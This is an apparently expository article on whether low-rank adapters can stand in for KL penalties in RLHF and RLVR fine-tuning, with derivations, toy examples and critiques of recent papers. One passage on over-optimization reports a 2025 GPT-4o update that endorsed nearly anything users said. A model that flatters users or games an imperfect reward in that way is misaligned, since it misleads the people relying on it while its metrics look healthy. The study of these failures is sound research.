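# Low-rank adapters as an implicit regularizer in alignment fine-tuning

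## Adapters, KL penalties and policy drift

Alignment fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model to behave as its developers intend, such as by following instructions or declining certain requests. Developers also want the model to keep the abilities it already has, such as translating and writing code, so most recipes limit how far training can move it. The usual limit is a KL penalty, which subtracts reward in proportion to the gap between the model's outputs and those of a frozen earlier copy. Many teams also train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small add-on to the weights, mainly to save memory. The adapter may limit change as well, and the idea that it could make the penalty unnecessary goes back at least to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), which covered runs with an adapter and no penalty.

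A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, which makes it a *policy* in reinforcement-learning terms, meaning a rule that selects actions. The *reference model* is the frozen model from which training starts, and *policy drift* is the distance between the policy's output distribution and the reference model's.

### How alignment fine-tuning works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest of the three, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in those responses. InstructGPT, an early and much-copied example, used about 13,000 training prompts and a team of about 40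 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Reward-based training needs only a score for each response. Developers usually have people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, then fit a *reward model* to their choices. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores, and a one-point lead gives a 73% chance of being preferred. In mathematics or programming, an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model. The policy generates responses, the reward model or automatic check scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

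The algorithms differ in how they define "better" and how they limit each step. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a second network, the value model, predicts the reward still to come at each token, and the update depends on how far the outcome was above or below that prediction. PPO also clips the update, so the gradient for a token is zero once its probability has moved by more than a set ratio in the favoured direction. As Lambert explains, this ratio compares the current policy with the one that generated the latest batch of data, so many small, clipped steps can still take the policy far from the reference model.

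*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that work), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need for both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss measures each probability against the reference model's.

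### Why an imperfect reward causes trouble

Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly even under good conditions. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of their labelers and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the held-out labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. That is respectable, since the training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But it measures accuracy on the kind of text that labelers had compared. Reinforcement learning favors any response that scores highly, including those whose high scores are wrong, and as the policy drifts, its responses look less like the text labelers judged.

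The result is *over-optimization*, which Lambert describes as a training metric that keeps rising while performance elsewhere eventually falls. In obvious cases the text itself degenerates. Lambert's examples include repeated passages, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that reaches a wildly wrong answer. The model can also end up giving only one kind of high-scoring response. Other cases are harder to spot. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. The replies were fluent, so a check for garbled text would have passed them.

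Fine-tuning can also cause *forgetting*, a loss of performance on tasks that the fine-tuning data does not cover, even when the reward is not faulty. For example, if a model is rewarded for helpful replies to customers and no customer asks for French translation, the reward does not prevent updates that damage translation. Forgetting caused by alignment training is called an *alignment tax*. Ouyang and colleagues found one in their PPO models, which performed worse than the original GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation.

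### The KL penalty

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with trainable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The formula averages, over the policy's own responses, the log of how much likelier each one has become. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Since nobody can sum over all possible responses, trainers estimate it from samples.

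KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. *Reverse KL*, the version above, averages over the policy's outputs, so it is large when the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. *Forward KL*, KL(reference || policy), averages over the reference model's outputs, so it is large when responses that are common under the reference model become improbable under the policy. For example, if the reference model assigns two responses probabilities of 50% each and the policy assigns them 90% and 10%, reverse KL is 0.37 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and forward KL is 0.51.

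A *KL penalty* puts reverse KL into the training objective. Rafailov and colleagues write the standard form as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of drift. At $\beta = 0.04$, ten nats of drift subtract 0.4 points, so they improve the objective only if they raise the reward by more than 0.4 points.

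Under this objective, the optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy produces the better one 2.7 times as often at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$. With a small coefficient, the reward therefore has much more influence than the reference model on which response the policy produces, if training runs long enough to reach the optimum.

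Implementations put the KL penalty in different places. PPO recipes usually subtract it from the reward at each token, so it adds up over a response. *DeepSeekMath* instead makes it a separate term in the GRPO loss, averaged over the tokens of each response, with a coefficient of 0.04. The same $\beta$ can therefore restrain the policy by quite different amounts, and "a small KL penalty" means little without the recipe.

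DPO has no visible KL term, but it has the constraint. Rafailov and colleagues obtained its loss by taking the optimal policy just described, solving for the reward, and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

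with $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Both $\beta$ and the reference model are still there. An adapter that behaves well under DPO is thus poor evidence that adapters can do without a penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues say the KL penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves the variety of the policy's outputs. The evidence that it prevents forgetting is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues tried raising the KL coefficient to eliminate their alignment tax, but reward fell significantly and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better and reduced reward only slightly. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, while the losses appeared on other inputs.

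Drift on the training prompts is still informative. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forward KL, measured only on the new task, closely predicted forgetting on older tasks ($R^2 = 0.96$) across several kinds of supervised and reinforcement learning. This is in some tension with the InstructGPT result but does not contradict it, because a quantity can track forgetting well across training methods even if reducing it with a penalty fails to restore a particular skill.

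### The low-rank adapter

*Full fine-tuning* trains every weight of the model. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheaper alternative, freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some or all of the weight matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

$W$ is a frozen matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. $B$ is tall and thin ($d$ by $r$), and $A$ is short and wide ($r$ by $k$). Only $B$ and $A$ change during training. The *rank* $r$ is their shared inner dimension. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ pieces, each of which responds to a single direction in the layer's input and adds to its output along a single direction, so $r$ caps the number of independent directions the update can use. The *scaling factor* $\alpha$ is a constant that multiplies the update. Hu and colleagues observed that, with the Adam optimizer, tuning $\alpha$ is roughly the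 same as tuning the learning rate.

Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero, $W'$ equals $W$, and the policy is exactly the reference model, with a KL of zero. Full fine-tuning from the same checkpoint also starts at zero KL, so this is not a safety feature of adapters, although it is sometimes described as one. The two methods differ in which weights they can reach during training.

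Low-rank adapters have far fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning. A typical 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ hold 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.39% of the full count. The adapter's parameter count is the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, so at rank 2,048 it has as many trainable numbers as the matrix it modifies. As the rank rises further, the restriction disappears. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning when it is applied to all weight matrices at their full rank and the bias terms are trained too.

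The 0.39% figure measures only how many numbers are trainable, not how much the model can change. The formula does not limit the size of the entries in $B$ and $A$, so even a rank-1 update with large enough entries could wreck the model's output.

### Explicit and implicit regularization

Regularization is anything in training that favours some solutions over others that would earn a similar score. A KL penalty is *explicit* regularization because it is a term in the objective, with a chosen coefficient. An *implicit regularizer* is a feature of the training setup that has such an effect without being a term in the objective. If adapters do limit drift, they are implicit regularizers. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to save resources (it cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes), so any restraint on the policy is a by-product.

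Raising $\beta$ directly increases the penalty on drift, whereas lowering the rank narrows the set of possible weight changes, so its effect on the outputs has to be measured.

It is also hard to attribute limited policy drift to an adapter, because the same run usually includes other implicit regularizers, such as a low learning rate or early stopping. Reinforcement learning may be another, since it trains on responses that the policy already produces with some frequency. In the experiments that Lambert describes, this use of the policy's own samples accounted for the whole difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have also turned the KL penalty off entirely, whether or not they use adapters. A LoRA run that goes well without a penalty is therefore only weak evidence that the adapter limited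 drift, because full fine-tuning without a penalty might have gone just as well.

### The question in testable form

To test whether an adapter can replace a KL penalty, we can measure whether a policy trained with an adapter drifts less than a fully fine-tuned one at equal reward, and whether the adapter preserves what the penalty would protect.

Drift should be compared at equal reward because an adapter trained with too low a learning rate will drift little simply by learning little. A *matched comparison* therefore compares the methods at the same reward, or the same performance on the target task, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. Separate tuning is essential because the best rates can differ widely. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a shared rate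 would handicap at least one of them.

In the same experiments, Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which suggests that adapters can attain equal reward. This supports using adapters for training, but it also gives reason to doubt that a low rank will prevent over-optimization. If one direction per matrix is enough to learn what a reward measures correctly, it may well be enough to learn the reward's errors too. The accuracy results don't show how far the policy drifts from the original model.

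The second question needs its own tests because KL is a single average, and two policies with the same KL can have changed in different ways. For example, one might have changed its tone while the other lost reading comprehension. The informative experiment is therefore to train four versions of a model, with and without an adapter and with and without a KL penalty, and compare them at the same reward on drift, text quality and variety, and tasks outside the training data.

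## What a rank limit and a KL penalty each rule out

A rank limit restricts the directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how large the change can be. A KL penalty discourages large changes in the model's outputs without restricting the direction of the weight change, so neither constraint implies the other.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty has a short proof, which also covers the policies that an adapter can reach. For a single prompt, define

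$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs gives $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log \pi^* - r/\beta + \log Z$. Substituting this into the KL between any policy $\pi$ and the reference model gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \log Z.$$

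Multiply by $\beta$, subtract the result from the expected reward, and the reward terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero at $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the objective everywhere else, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Kappen and Todorov worked out the same form in control theory in the 2000s, and language-model researchers later largely rediscovered it, as Dymetman recounts in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

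The last identity holds for any policy, including those in a restricted set. Dymetman (2026) concludes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing the penalized objective over such a set means finding the policy in it with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. An adapter trained with a penalty therefore has the same target as full fine-tuning with that penalty, and the rank limit affects only how close the policy can get. Without the penalty, training no longer has this target. If the reward is pass or fail, a policy that always gives one correct answer scores as well as one that gives every correct answer in the reference model's proportions.

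### A two-token example

Suppose the model must answer with one of two tokens. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the reward is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the second probability by $e \approx 2.72$, and normalizing 0.9 and 0.27 gives 0.77 and 0.23. The reverse KL is then about 0.07 nats, and any further shift would increase the penalty by more than the expected reward.

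Without the penalty, consider a rank-one adapter on the output layer, which turns a hidden vector $h$ into one *logit* (an unnormalized log-probability) per token. With two tokens, the update $\Delta W = b a^\top$, where $a = h/\|h\|^2$ and $b = (-c/2,\; c/2)$, raises the second logit relative to the first by exactly $c$, and its rank is one for any nonzero $c$.

| Policy | Shift in logit gap | Probability of rewarded token | Reverse KL (nats) | Reward minus KL |
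|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Penalized optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Rank-one update, $c = 5$ | 5 | 0.94 | 1.96 | −1.02 |
| Rank-one update, $c = 10$ | 10 | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 |

The update with $c = 5$ drifts about 27 times as far from the reference model as the penalized optimum does. KL levels off at 2.30 nats only because the reference model already assigned the rewarded token a 10% probability. For a response with a reference probability of one in a million, it would level off at 13.8 nats.

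In this example the KL penalty shifts the logit gap by exactly $1/\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.2$ the optimum is the update with $c = 5$. The coefficient determines where training should stop, which rank does not do. Without a penalty, the stopping point depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the shrinking gradient. The gradient falls only from 0.09 at the start to 0.05 at $c = 5$, and it never reaches zero.

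The same arithmetic covers full responses when an automatic check marks them right or wrong, with "right" and "wrong" in place of the two tokens. Dymetman shows that the two-token formula gives the smallest KL at which any policy can reach a given success rate. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, no training method can reach 94% for less than 1.96 nats. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits reverse KL on a prompt into this unavoidable part and two others:

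$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(z)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big) + z\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}) + (1-z)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{-}\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-}).$$

Here $q$ and $z$ are the success rates before and after training, $\mathrm{Bern}$ is a yes/no distribution with the given success rate, and the plus and minus signs mark the distributions among correct and incorrect answers, respectively. If an adapter and full fine-tuning reach the same success rate on a prompt, their first terms are equal, so the adapter can drift less only if it changes the mix of correct answers or the mix of incorrect answers less.

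### What low rank does exclude

A rank-one adapter on the output layer changes the logits for hidden vector $h$ by $(a \cdot h)\,b$. The vector $b$ is the same on every prompt, and only the multiplier $a \cdot h$ varies. This is enough to produce any logit change on a single prompt, so the rank limit matters when different prompts need changes that aren't multiples of the same vector.

Suppose training should raise token 1 relative to token 2 on one prompt, and token 3 relative to token 4 on another. A rank-two adapter can do this. A rank-one adapter can do it only by applying both changes to both prompts. Low rank therefore makes it hard to fit many unrelated changes, such as separate memorized answers to thousands of questions. It can also add drift, because changes meant for some prompts also affect others.

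The restriction is looser in practice. Developers usually put adapters on many matrices, and a change in an early layer passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the logits, so the resulting logit changes can span more than $r$ directions.

### What a small weight change costs in KL

For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, a local formula connects the two constraints:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big].$$

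$F$ is the *Fisher matrix*, which measures how sharply the output probabilities change with movement in each direction. The first-order term is zero because KL has its minimum, zero, at $\delta = 0$. Forward and reverse KL agree to second order.

In the two-token example, the only parameter that matters is the logit gap, and $F = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. For a shift of 0.1, the formula gives 0.00045 nats, and the true value is 0.00047. For a shift of 1, it gives 0.045 when the true value is 0.073, and for a shift of 5, it gives 1.1 when the true value is 1.96. The error grows with the shift, so the formula is accurate for single steps but not for whole training runs.

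For a rank-one change $ba^\top$ to a layer with input $x$, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a \cdot x)^2\,(b \cdot g)^2\big],$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The change is cheap if the layer's inputs seldom point along $a$, or if the output probabilities barely respond to $b$. It is costly if typical inputs point along $a$ and the probabilities are sensitive to $b$. Rank has no place in this calculation. A rank-one step of length 0.1 along a direction with curvature 10 costs 0.05 nats. A step of the same length spread over a hundred directions with curvature 0.01 costs a thousandth of that.

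A method could therefore deliberately choose directions that increase the KL divergence only slightly. *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) proposes starting the adapter in the $r$ candidate directions with the lowest estimated Fisher information. Standard LoRA doesn't select directions this way because it initializes $A$ randomly.

At a fixed rank, an adapter's starting directions and their scale can greatly affect training. In *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rank-16 adapters and no KL penalty, and compared several ways of initializing the adapters. Standard LoRA averaged 62.4% on five benchmarks. PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter along each matrix's largest singular directions (the ones it amplifies most), averaged 4.6% and had by far the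 highest KL. This KL compares the policy before and after an update, so it measures step size, not total drift from the reference model. PiSSA also scales its starting matrices by the singular values, which enlarges the updates. When Zhang and colleagues removed the scaling but kept the directions, KL fell and reward collapsed later and less severely, so both scale and direction contributed.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that PiSSA had the same weakness at ranks 8, 32 and 64, often collapsing earlier than standard LoRA at the higher learning rates. They propose that reinforcement learning mostly avoids the largest singular directions, and that freezing the original weights discourages movement toward those directions. This explains how an adapter could restrain a policy more plausibly than a count of directions does, but it is incomplete. They identified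 sensitive weights by a proxy, the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix, because computing curvature directly would have taken too much compute.

If one ignores interactions between layers, the Fisher cost is a sum of non-negative terms, one per layer. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes that freezing a layer lowers this estimate if the updates to the other layers stay the same. This gives some support to the conjecture in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* that LoRA discourages large deviations "in parameter space" by freezing most of the weights. But at equal reward, the other updates rarely stay the same, because the remaining layers have to supply what the frozen ones would have contributed. That may require larger changes or changes with a higher Fisher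 cost.

### A bound that rises with rank

In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a limit on KL from the rank itself. Their Theorem 4.6 concerns a single layer with logits $z = W_0x + BAx$ and a sigmoid on each output, trained for $t$ steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with learning rate $\eta$. The matrix $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and $G$ caps the gradient at the logits. The entries of the inputs and of the starting matrices $A_0$ and $B_0$ are random with unit variance.

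1. Sum the gradient steps to get the total changes $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$. To first order, the logits on a test input $x$ change by $B_0\,\Delta A\,x + \Delta B\,A_0\,x$.
2. The slope of the log-sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so no log-probability changes by more than its logit does.
3. If the largest change in a log-probability is $m$, then KL is at most $m e^m$.
4. Bound $m$ by the sizes of the matrices: $m \le \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\|\Delta A\| + \|A_0\|\|\Delta B\|\big)$.
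5. Each step can enlarge $A$ and $B$ by at most a fixed proportion, so their growth over $t$ steps is at most compound growth, $(1 + \eta\sqrt{k}\,G)^t$.
6. Random-matrix theory gives the starting sizes, roughly $\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{k}$ for $A_0$ and $\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{r}$ for $B_0$.

The result, up to constants and terms of order $\eta^2$, is

$$\mathrm{KL} \lesssim S e^{S}, \qquad S = C\,(2\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{k})^2, \qquad C = \eta\sqrt{k}\,G\,t\,(1 + \eta\sqrt{k}\,G)^t.$$

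The right-hand side increases with rank, but it is only an upper bound, so the KL itself could stay flat or fall.

The ceiling also rises slowly with rank. For a matrix with $d = k = 2048$, the squared factor is about 8,930 at rank 4 and 12,800 at rank 128, so a 32-fold increase in rank makes it only 1.43 times as large. At rank 2,048, where the rank limit no longer excludes anything, the squared factor is 3.7 times its value at rank 4.

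The bound can depend strongly on rank only through the exponential, which has a large effect only when the bound is already too loose to be useful. If the bound is 1 nat at rank 4, it is 1.8 nats at rank 128. For it to grow tenfold between those ranks, it must already be about 400 nats at rank 4. With $G = 1$, no hidden constants, and the learning rate ($5 \times 10^{-6}$) and 300 steps of the paper's own GRPO runs, $S$ is about 650 at rank 4, and the bound exceeds $10^{280}$ nats. KL rose with rank in those runs, but this theorem cannot explain how much it rose.

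Much of that implausible value comes from the assumed starting matrices. Standard LoRA starts $B$ at zero and gives $A$ much smaller entries. With those values, $S$ would be far smaller and the exponential would have little effect. For a square matrix, the growth from rank 4 to rank 128 would return to about 1.43.

The theorem also leaves out the scaling factor $\alpha/r$. Under SGD, this factor enters the first update twice, once through the gradient of $B$ and once when the product $BA$ is added to the weights. If $\alpha$ stays fixed while rank increases from 4 to 128, these two scalings together shrink the update by a factor of 1,024. A bound that included the scaling could easily fall as rank increases.

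The proof also has gaps. Rottman and colleagues identify the $\sqrt{r}$ in step 4 as the mechanism behind the effect, but it comes from a loose inequality, and the direct one has no $\sqrt{r}$. The final formula then drops the whole factor $\sqrt{rk}$, although it should keep $\sqrt{k}$, the typical length of the test input. The proof also treats a cap on each entry of the gradient as a cap on its total length. And the sigmoid outputs are separate yes/no probabilities, whereas the KL formula in the proof needs a single distribution that sums to one. Rottman and colleagues present the theorem as qualitative intuition, and list among its limits the single layer, the sigmoid and the use of SGD where practice uses AdamW. But with these gaps, the theorem does not explain why rank matters, even qualitatively.

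A simpler calculation predicts that KL rises with rank, at least at first. Zhang and colleagues show that when $B$ starts at zero, the first SGD step is the full fine-tuning step multiplied by $A_0^\top A_0$ (leaving out the factor $\alpha/r$). If $A_0$ projects onto $r$ random directions in a 2,048-dimensional input space, the step keeps on average 0.2% of the full step's squared length at rank 4 and 6.25% at rank 128. KL is locally quadratic, so it should grow roughly in proportion to rank. But this effect depends on using the same learning rate at every rank, so the low-rank policy has probably learned less too.

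### Where policy gradient ends up

Reinforcement learning may favour nearby solutions without either an adapter or a penalty. In *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), Theorem 5.2 concerns *policy gradient*, the family of methods that raise the probability of the policy's own high-reward responses. With a pass/fail reward, they treat each round of training as two projections. The first discards the policy's failing responses and rescales the rest, which gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL from the current policy. The second moves the policy to the member of its family $\Pi$ that best fits that distribution. Repeated, the two projections converge to

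$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $P^*$ is the set of always-correct policies and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Among the always-correct policies it can represent, training thus selects the one closest to where it began.

The theorem as stated requires $\Pi$ to be convex. The detailed proof requires an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing constant. Every response must have nonzero probability, $\Pi$ must contain an always-correct policy, and each fit must be nearly exact. Strictly, these conditions conflict, because a policy that gives every response nonzero probability is sometimes wrong. The result therefore makes sense only as a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family.

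The condition that each fit be nearly exact also matters, because real training takes small gradient steps. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that under GRPO without a KL penalty, when one correct answer is more likely than another, the ratio of their probabilities is expected to grow at every step. The KL-closest solution would keep that ratio constant.

We can measure the discrepancy in the two-token example by splitting the rewarded token into two correct tokens, with reference probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02. The KL-closest policy with a 94% success rate keeps the 80:20 split, and its KL from the reference is 1.96 nats. If we instead follow the exact reward gradient with a free logit for each token, the likelier token has about 97% of the probability on correct tokens when the success rate reaches 94%, and the KL is 2.09 nats. With unlimited training,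 the likelier token's probability would approach 1 and the KL would approach 2.53 nats, compared with a minimum of 2.30 for a policy that is always correct. Policy gradient stays fairly close to the minimum here, but it does not converge to it.

The theorem suggests, though Shenfeld and colleagues do not draw this inference, that an adapter would drift at least as far as full fine-tuning if both methods ended at their closest always-correct policy. Full fine-tuning can reach every policy that a rank-$r$ adapter can, so its closest always-correct policy is at least as close as the adapter's.

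A toy model from Dymetman illustrates how a restriction can raise the minimum. Its outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model is correct about 35% of the time, so an unrestricted policy could always be correct with a KL divergence from the base model of $-\log 0.35$, or 1.05 nats. Dymetman restricts the policy so that each token depends only on the one before it. The last token then can't depend directly on the first, so a policy that is always correct can use at most three of the nine correct sequences. If it uses the three that repeat a single token, which hold about half of the base model's correct probability, the KL divergence is at least 1.7 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, training put 97% of the probability on one sequence, even with the KL penalty. Dymetman's restriction limits memory rather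 than rank, but the same inequality applies.

The inequality does not depend on convexity, but Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem needs a well-behaved family, and LoRA's is not convex. The average of two rank-one updates usually has rank two, and a network's outputs are not linear in its weights. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about where adapter training ends. An adapter might still drift less than full fine-tuning at equal reward if full fine-tuning ends well above the minimum drift it could achieve at that reward, for example because a high learning rate or noisy gradients carry it to a more distant solution. Any such advantage would come from the training path, which depends on the optimizer, learning rate and run length as well as the rank.

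## Choosing the rank: how many directions fine-tuning needs

A rank limit restricts learning only if the task needs more directions than the adapter has. Some researchers estimate that need by reducing the number of trainable parameters until performance falls, and others by comparing the amount of information in the training signal with the amount an adapter can store.

### Measuring intrinsic dimension

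The first method is older than LoRA. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with a toy problem. Training must adjust a vector of 1,000 entries so that the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred sum to 2, and so on for ten groups. From any solution, the vector can move in 990 independent directions without violating any of these ten constraints. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions, here 1,000 − 990 = 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) bases its general definition on the same subtraction.

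Nobody can count the constraints in a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate them by training in a random subspace:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the $D$ starting weights, $P$ is a random $D$ by $d$ matrix that stays fixed, and $z$ holds the $d$ trainable numbers, which start at zero. The procedure repeats the training with larger and larger $d$ until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. With a 100% threshold, tiny changes in accuracy changed the estimated $d$ a lot.

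Training a digit classifier with 199,210 weights took only about 750 dimensions. Across 20 such networks that differed in size by a factor of 24, the estimated number of dimensions varied by a factor of 1.33. The extra weights in larger networks added solutions without making the problem harder.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to language models, with the pretrained weights as $\theta_0$. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 dimensions to learn to recognize paraphrases from about 3,700 examples, and 774 for a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base, and its intrinsic dimension on six tasks fell steadily during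 pretraining.

They also found that larger pretrained models needed fewer dimensions, whereas size had made almost no difference in Li and colleagues' networks, which started from random weights. The size trend is less certain than the pretraining trend because it comes from existing models that differ in training method as well as size.

The 90% threshold is also lower than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy on a balanced yes/no task, the threshold is 76.5%. Guessing scores 50%, so a model can pass with about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

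LoRA appeared the following year, and Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, describe it as grounded in Aghajanyan and colleagues' hypothesis.

### What a small dimension guarantees

Aghajanyan and colleagues also derived a generalization bound. With $d$ trainable numbers and $m$ training examples, the error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most

$$\text{training error} + O\big(\sqrt{d/m}\big).$$

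Because $d$ numbers stored at a fixed precision can describe only so many different models, one of them is unlikely to fit all the examples by luck. For the paraphrase task, $\sqrt{207/3700}$ is 0.24. With 300 million weights in place of 207, it is about 285, which is useless as a limit on an error rate. The bound covers only models trained inside the subspace, so it doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning of the same model.

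Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended this kind of bound to reinforcement learning. For a reward between 0 and 1, $m$ training prompts and many sampled responses to each, the average reward on new prompts is, with probability $1-\delta$, at least

$$\text{training reward} - \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

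where $C$ is the size of the compressed weight change in bits. With 7,500 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, a 26-byte update loses at most about 0.10. A rank-1 adapter with three million 16-bit numbers gives a subtraction of 47, so the bound is empty even at the lowest rank. To get useful bounds, Zhu, Alur and Kang had to compress their updates far below the size of an ordinary adapter.

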